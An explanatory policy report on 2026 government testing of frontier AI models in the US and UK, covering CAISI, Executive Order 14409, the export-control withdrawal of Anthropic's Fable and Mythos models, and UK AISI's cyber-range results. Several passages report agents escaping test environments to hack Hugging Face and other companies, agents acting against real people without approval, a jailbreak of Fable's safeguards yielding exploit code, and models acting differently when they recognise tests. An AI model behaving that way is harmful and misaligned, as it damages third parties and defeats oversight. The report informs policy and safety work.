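Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute and described its remit as clearer and more focused. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce described the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

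Voluntary testing in the US continued under a new administration, despite the change of tone. The CFPB, by contrast, had scrapped its no-action letters within two years of a similar change of administration.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

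That official figure counts evaluations, and a single model can go through several. CAISI also gave the total just after mentioning work on models before and after release. The number of models the government examined before release therefore can't be worked out from this total.

According to the announcement, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which UK AISI also asks for. Specialists from other agencies can join the testing through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing on classified premises.

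### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, after postponing it in May. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had given the government 90 days of early access, but the final version allowed no more than 30.

Most of the order concerns defending computer networks, which helps explain the design of its testing scheme. A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to attackers, but also to defenders if they get it first. Section 2 therefore directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding these flaws and distributing repairs. It also directed them to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate.

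Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers, who would help design it. The benchmark would include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". CAISI does not appear in the order, although the agencies had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

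The director of the NSA decides on coverage after consulting other officials. In the White House's published text, "such a determination" could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model passes it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and criticizes the arrangement because no outside expert could catch the NSA's errors. The NSA probably knows more about offensive hacking than any other agency, but this doesn't guarantee that its benchmark measures the right thing.

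Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The government's 30 days of access run up to the date when selected partners get the model, and the public may get it weeks later. News outlets often described the 30 days as access before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), for example, called it a month of "pre-publication access". The difference matters because the partners are supposed to use the time before public release to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If the 30 days ran up to public release, the government and the partners would have to share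 that time.

### Following a model through the process

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model called Kestrel and hopes to release it publicly on May 1. On March 1, the developer asks the government whether Kestrel is a covered frontier model. Asking is voluntary, and the order does not name an office that handles such requests. CAISI calls itself the industry's main point of contact for testing, but the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered.

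The order does not specify who then runs the benchmark, how long this may take, or whether the developer must supply a version of Kestrel without safeguards. The threshold is classified, so the developer may have little idea how close its model is to it, although officials may share their assessments "as appropriate".

Testers need access to Kestrel to learn whether it is covered, but the 30-day provision applies only to covered models. The order does not specify whether time spent on this assessment, for example two weeks, counts toward the 30 days.

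On March 15 the NSA decides that Kestrel is covered. The developer gives the government access for 25 days, until April 9, though five days would also have met the terms of the order. Officials have to protect Kestrel from theft and leaks and respect the developer's intellectual property. The order does not specify what they should do with the model in that time. They could test it further, use it to look for flaws in government networks, or both. The developer does not have to change its plans, whatever the results.

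Meanwhile, the developer and officials choose the trusted partners, perhaps three banks, an electricity company and a security firm. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, no limit on their number, and no way to resolve disagreements. A bank that gets Kestrel early can repair its systems before attackers have a similar tool, which gives it an advantage over competing banks that were left out. Project XL also gave its participants an advantage over competitors, but the EPA had to publish each site-specific rule for public comment.

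The partners start using Kestrel on April 9, about three weeks before the public release. The order sets no minimum length for this stage, so the developer could have released the model publicly on April 10. If it had skipped the partners, the government's 30 days would have had no clear end date.

In July the developer releases an improved version of Kestrel. The order does not specify whether the developer should ask for a new decision. Frequent software updates created the same problem for the FDA, which eventually got a legal basis for approving planned changes in advance. The problem could matter more for AI models, because an update can add dangerous abilities that the tested version lacked.

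### A framework finished in private

The final framework may answer some of these questions. The administration completed it by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It had still not been published as of September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

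Companies know more about the voluntary testing than the public does. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House had invited Anthropic to a meeting on August 4 about the tests. OpenAI and Google were reportedly also invited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the week before to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models.

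The government has to consult developers to some extent, because it cannot test a model without their help and the order called for a joint design. This consultation carries the same risk that Fahy identified in the British financial sandbox, where firms wrote the first draft of their own compliance standards. Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies shaped the tests.

### CAISSI, a small agency with a large task

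In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its work is largely unchanged. It still signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations, while the NSA and its partners are responsible for the classified benchmark under the order. The government has not publicly explained how the two processes relate, or whether a developer that cooperates with one must repeat the work for the other.

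CAISI is small for this task. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Britain has far fewer frontier developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support.

The center's leadership has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Testers need long working relationships with developers to learn how to get the best performance from each new model, so this turnover could weaken the testing even if the technical staff stay. The center has also lost some staff.

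The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, also reported in November that officials had asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

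A warning about a dangerous model could sooner reach people with the power to act on it, but those people would also have more opportunity to change it. No reports so far show that anyone has altered a result. However, the arrangement reduces the distance from politics that made a standards agency a reassuring place for this work in 2023.

CAISI has stopped publishing reports on how particular systems performed, but it still issues technical guidance. In late 2026, NIST asked for comments by February 22, 2027, on the center's draft practices for measuring uplift. These practices may help standardize human uplift studies.

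The White House has added other voluntary measures. In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

### When the test itself causes harm

Testing itself now carries risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

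Government testers have had a similar problem. During a routine cyber evaluation, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without its approval. These incidents matter because testers deliberately remove a model's safeguards and encourage it to attack. Doing this in a simulated network is safe only if the model cannot get out.

CAISSI has published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. Better isolation will probably make tests slower and more expensive, which is difficult for an agency with $10 million a year.

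### Which government sees a model first?

UK AISI has more money than CAISI and a broader scientific program. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's purpose as building expertise inside government to understand AI systems as they develop. But most of the models the institute wants to see first belong to American companies, so its access depends on those companies and on what the US government will tolerate.

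In 2024 the US and UK institutes tested the same model in the same period before its release. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, reported that in September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

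The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This has some logic, because if a model can find flaws in American networks, each additional group with access might leak the model or its discoveries. But delay also has a drawback for the United States, because British testers have their own private tasks and methods, and even in a short period before release they may notice something that American testers miss.

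The request seems to have had an effect. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, explaining that access was at first limited to American organizations. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this but said the institute still had strong relationships with all frontier developers. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. At the time of the episode, several of its staff had reportedly taken leave because of stress.

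The White House then reversed its position, according to an October 11 Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without going against the administration. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed this. It is unclear from the report whether American testers still expect to go first, with British testers following before public release.

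By December 1, UK AISI had published results from testing the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards turned off. Testing it that way required OpenAI's cooperation, but may have taken place after the model's release.

The executive order could restore the American lead in another way. If UK AISI counts as a "trusted partner", which the order does not specify for foreign governments, a developer that follows the framework would give the US government a covered model up to 30 days before British testers see it. In Kestrel's case, the British would have received the model on April 9, leaving time for their automated tests but perhaps not for their most thorough work.

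### What the testing covers

The three testing arrangements overlap on cyberattacks but differ on almost everything else.

| | NSA process under the order | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| American models before release | If the developer takes part | Under voluntary agreements | If the developer offers access |
| Chinese open-weight models | No early access expected | After release | After release |
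| Models used only inside a company | Developer may ask whether a model is covered | If the developer offers access | If the developer offers access |

CAISI has announced agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These include the makers of the strongest public models. Meta, which also develops advanced AI, was not among the companies named in 2024 or May 2026. The government has not published which developers have joined the framework under the executive order, so outsiders cannot calculate a participation rate.

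Biological risk is the largest subject missing from the order. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could give a novice expert-level help with a dangerous virus and still fall below the threshold because it was poor at hacking. This is less likely for general-purpose models, which tend to be strong at both. But even when the NSA designates a model, the order doesn't require anyone to test the model's knowledge of biology.

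In the United States, CAISSI is responsible for voluntary testing of frontier models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the center focuses on. The list does not mention the risk of people losing control of a model, although the incidents of 2026 suggest that this risk is no longer purely speculative.

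Chinese developers have no known agreement to let the American or British government test their models before release. However, many of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on June 16, 2026, and CAISI assessed it afterwards. CAISI had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. CAISI and UK AISI also made a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading American models.

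Open weights make testing easier in some ways. Testers need no permission, can examine a model for as long as they like, and can try to remove its safeguards by training it further. CAISI also checks foreign models for hidden "backdoors" that might make them misbehave under particular conditions. But a warning after release comes too late to stop people from downloading the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, including any that American companies plan to publish. The order does not exclude these models, but its staged access would protect defenders only until the weights were released.

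Models that stay inside a company are harder to cover, because the order's access period depends on a planned release. A developer may ask whether an internal model is covered, but if it has no plan to share the model, the order sets no time for the government to see it. CAISI's agreements are more flexible, and its evaluations had included unreleased models by May 2026, though some of those may have been waiting for release.

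A model can do damage before it is released. An OpenAI agent reached Hugging Face from a testing environment, and a company's staff may give an internal model more access to computers and code than any customer would. A check shortly before release would come too late to prevent harm during development.

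## What legal authority stands behind the testing, and can developers refuse?

No federal law requires American developers to let the government test a model before release, so developers can legally refuse. But ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Developers now have to consider whether they could face similar action if they refuse a testing request.

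Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But Section 5 in the White House text preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. It also says that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer could not win in court just by showing that officials had ignored Section 3(c).

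The president probably could not have made testing compulsory. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argued that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in a statute.

Unlike Britain's financial regulator, the government therefore has no approval process that it can relax or speed up for developers that cooperate. To get them to cooperate, it has to offer something else, or they have to fear the consequences of refusing.

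### Why developers take part

The government can offer developers knowledge. Intelligence agencies know how foreign hackers work and which networks are exposed, and the order lets officials share their assessments of a model with its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to testing in 2024, well before the government had restricted any model, which suggests that fear of restrictions was not their only motive.

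Developers can also gain influence over the framework and the choice of trusted partners. The Just Security essay argued that leading companies could use this influence to gain legitimacy from the government and exclude competitors. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own proposals, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. A company might want this because it expects to pass more easily than smaller rivals, or because it thinks the tests are necessary.

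Government testing can also improve a company's reputation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic defended its safeguards partly by pointing out that American and British government testers had helped probe them before launch.

Government contracts also give officials leverage over developers. In February 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours.

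Anthropic sued in March. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, writing that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in a federal appeals court in Washington.

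The Pentagon dispute affects how developers think about refusing, though it was not about testing. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), developers may be free to release a model over the government's objections, but they know they could face legal and financial retaliation.

### Two models withdrawn and another delayed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

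Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's position that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws.

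On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

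When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

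Also on June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned on July 1.

The government attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

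GPT-5.6 went through more testing at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the model a "green light". OpenAI released it to the public the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

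It is hard to tell whether the public became safer as a result. Nobody outside the talks knows what OpenAI changed. Anthropic trained a new filter that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported, but the filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. All the other models Anthropic tested, including some of its own older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. The delay may have given defenders some time to repair their systems, but no one has published an estimate of how much they repaired.

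### Was the Commerce Department's letter legal?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To justify the Anthropic order, the government has to show that it could act by private letter, that the rules it cited covered these models, and that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export.

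BIS has well-established authority to require a license for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They usually concern particular customers, though, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

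The rules Lutnick cited fit the order poorly. One of them, section 744.22 of the export regulations, covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied to all foreigners, whatever their nationality or occupation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

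Lutnick also cited a part of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits an advanced AI model better. But on June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the act's procedures for consulting other agencies and notifying the public before it identified the models as such a technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked about the evidence for the order and whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard.

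The hardest point for the government is whether using a model counts as an export. Anthropic would clearly be exporting Fable if it sent the model's weights to a laboratory abroad. It might also be exporting the weights if it showed them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to that person's home country.

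Ordinary users never receive the weights. They send prompts to Anthropic's computers, which run the model and return answers. According to the Harvard essay, calling this a "release" of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release on its own, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's computers, as a service outside these rules.

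The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal a lot about it. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this.

But the rules for ordinary software weaken this argument. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every answer one.

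Another argument, raised by Rozenshtein, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, including tools for cyberattacks. If Fable told a foreign user how to build such a tool, that answer might be an export, and the user would have received it. This argument supports restricting particular dangerous answers better than it supports banning every use of the model. The letter restricted the models themselves, so foreigners could not use Fable even for harmless tasks such as planning a holiday.

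In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. A court could read this as a sign that BIS did not already have the power to control remote use, although a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for software already widely available to the public, an argument the Harvard essay described as plausible. However, Anthropic had made Fable widely available to use but had not published the model itself, so the exception might not apply. The argument would also be awkward for Anthropic to make, because it says only its servers ever hold the model.

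### A customer goes to court

Anthropic negotiated with the government over the export order, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute and that the models' answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions.

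The department lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December. The government could argue that there is nothing left to decide, but Legion could answer that Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions. Unless a court rules on this case or a similar one, it will remain unclear whether the department can legally impose such controls again.

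Even an order that is probably illegal can put strong pressure on a developer. Suppose an order blocks a model that earns $50 million a week, and a court would take 24 weeks to overturn it, roughly as long as Anthropic waited for Judge Lin's August ruling. A developer that was certain to win would still lose $1.2 billion in sales. It would lose only $250 million if it accepted changes that cost $100 million and put the model back on sale in three weeks. A judge could reduce this pressure by suspending the order early, but the developer can't count on that.

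### The case for acting quickly

The government had stronger reasons for concern than the minor flaws in Amazon's report. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic described as the best hacking model available. Amazon found a gap in those safeguards within days of the launch. Officials could reasonably worry that someone else would find a larger one, and they could not take back stolen data or undo an attack.

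According to Sacks, the government tried persuasion first and used export controls as a last resort. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quoted this and concluded that officials had wanted to block Fable for everyone, including Americans, and had used export controls because they were available. If so, the order makes more sense as an emergency measure but is harder to defend as a use of export law.

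Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He was answering a question about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, also allowed that the order might be a response, though possibly a misguided or disproportionate one, to a legitimate security concern.

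The weakness in this defense is that the government has not published its evaluation. Anthropic has billions of dollars at stake, but its evidence is at least specific. The company named eight models that could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model beyond the reach of American export controls. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

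### Is this licensing in practice?

The White House denies that it licenses models. After Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had been cleared for release, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its limited preview as voluntary.

Critics on both the left and the right argue that the testing is not truly voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that it is voluntary "in name only", because punishing one company implicitly threatens the others. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agreed and complained that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to win approval.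 PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "almost vibes-based".

The practice resembles licensing in some ways but not others.

| | A typical licensing system | Frontier models, June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company apply before release? | Yes | No |
| Are the criteria public? | Usually | No |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes | It withdrew Anthropic's models on disputed authority; OpenAI agreed to a delay |
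| Can a company appeal? | Usually, through a set procedure | Only by suing or negotiating |

The critics are right that the government effectively decided when two leading companies could sell their best models. But this happened within a single month, before the administration had finished its framework, and a developer that released a model without asking would still have broken no law. The term "licensing" also overstates how clear the requirements were, since a company with a license usually knows how it earned the license and how it could lose it.

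Kessler came close to confirming the threat at the July hearing, when a Democratic congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that developers who skip the path in the executive order have now seen what could follow, because BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. This answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

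Some critics suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The digital-rights group EFF argued that the government had repeatedly singled out the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by citing the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. But *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as showing that the policy did not apply only to Anthropic. The administration did treat the companies differently, since it asked OpenAI but ordered Anthropic, though if Sacks is right, Anthropic had already turned down a request.

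### Should the power come from a statute?

Many of those who objected to the letter want the government to be able to block a dangerous model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by outside experts two days before the letter arrived. On June 12 the company repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

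The argument for binding review is that a voluntary scheme can't cover a developer that doesn't want to join. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) proposed starting with cybersecurity, where a legal threshold is easier to define than for biological weapons because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't. The Fable dispute partly undercuts this reasoning, because both sides accepted that the model had found the flaws but disagreed about whether this mattered when weaker models could find them too.

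Others prefer to keep testing voluntary and remove the threat. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that CAISI already tests leading models without coercive powers, and that officials could use control over releases to demand political concessions. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warned that the government could shut down a model whenever someone reported a flaw, even though all software has flaws.

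A statute would not remove these dangers, since officials can abuse a formal power as well as an informal one. But it could require them to give reasons, set a deadline, and let a court review the decision. It could also give them milder options. Rasser (2026) observes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies, so it resorts to emergency controls and private pressure. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The rating would depend on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it.

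### What pressure does to trust

The threat of export controls appears to have increased cooperation. After the restrictions were lifted, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and a significant amount of computing power. This fits the earlier evidence that a credible threat leads more firms to join voluntary programs.

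However, Anthropic had already cooperated with American testers before releasing Fable, and it still received the letter three days after the launch. In the participation formula, a threat encourages a firm to join only if joining makes punishment less likely. AI developers have nothing like the no-enforcement-action letters that Britain's financial regulator could issue, and Kessler's remark only implied that those who follow the order's path will be safer.

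Developers also have a new reason to be careful about what they show the testers, because they now have to assume that a worrying result could reach officials who can take their product off the market. CAISI is not a regulator, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, which is. When a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable, Kessler said that this kind of assessment was CAISI's job. He did not say that CAISI had recommended the order, and CAISI's later tests may have helped Anthropic get the models back.

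Fear of this could make the testing less informative even if developers keep taking part. A developer will probably still hand over its model, because a refusal would be obvious. It can more easily hold back other things the testers need, such as its own worrying results, the techniques that bring out the model's best performance, and frank conversations with its engineers, and the testers may not notice that any of these are missing.

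## What can government testers find out, and what do they tell the public?

Skilled government testers can learn a lot about what a model can do if its developer gives them the right version and enough time. They learn much less about what happens inside the company, because the company chooses what else to show them. The public learns less than the testers do. Britain has published detailed results for some recent models, but the US government has not released its testing framework, and its main testing center no longer reports how individual models performed.

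### What a test result depends on

A tester who has only the public version of a model cannot see past its refusals. Deeper access solves that problem but leaves others.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | What the tester may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | Whether ordinary users can get dangerous help | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do for a determined attacker | Whether the safeguards would have stopped that attacker |
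| The model's written reasoning | How it reached an answer, and whether it cheated | Anything the model does not write down |
| Company records and staff | How fast abilities are growing, including in unreleased models | Whatever the company declines to share |

Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may hide some or all of it from users. To study how much this text reveals, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gave models questions that they could realistically answer only by using clues, then checked whether an automated monitor could catch them doing so. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the monitor almost always had enough information to tell that it had used one. METR also reported in 2025 that it trusted its results for OpenAI's GPT-5 more after reading the model's reasoning and getting OpenAI's answers to a checklist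 of questions. Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, so testers have another reason to want the reasoning as well as the score.

A tester's skill can change the result. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the task. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap "harness", the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, then closed the gap. A tester who stopped after the first round would have seen only Mythos as a concern.

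The version the tester receives also matters. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives UK AISI's figures for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The later version completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one in 3 of 10. That difference alone is weak evidence that the later version is more capable, since chance would produce a lead at least that large nearly one time in five. The later version's 3 successes in 10 attempts on a simulated industrial control system are better evidence, because no earlier model had completed that attack. If a developer keeps training a model after testing ends, the public may get a more capable model than the one tested.

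### A British test of two OpenAI models

UK AISI's report of December 1, 2026, on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a government tester can find out with good access. The institute tested both models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses. These included signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that protects individual computers.

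Each run began on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. The model had to recover the scrambled password, or "hash", of the built-in administrator account for the company's research division. The hash would let it control the division's Windows systems. AISI gave the model only this goal and did not plant a route for it to find, though it had planted one in the easier network that Mythos Preview first completed in April.

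| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

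Succeeding in 12 out of 12 attempts is enough to show that the model can usually break into this network, for less than many companies pay a security consultant for a day. The model could still sometimes fail, since even with a true success rate of 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row in about one of every 20 such tests.

Testers need to allow long runs. If they had stopped each run after 24 hours, they would have recorded GPT-6 Astra as failing in more than half of them. During the runs, the models did something close to research. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on any of its earlier networks.

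The institute listed many reasons not to treat Zero Energy as a real company. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had no security team watching for intruders, no real users and no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on. Its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. One of these, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets, so turning it off may have made a secret easier to recover.

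AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach the protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The results therefore overstate how well the models would do against the network as AISI designed it. The mistake probably does not explain the difference between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed every time.

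Other conditions made the models look weaker than they might be in practice. AISI said that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

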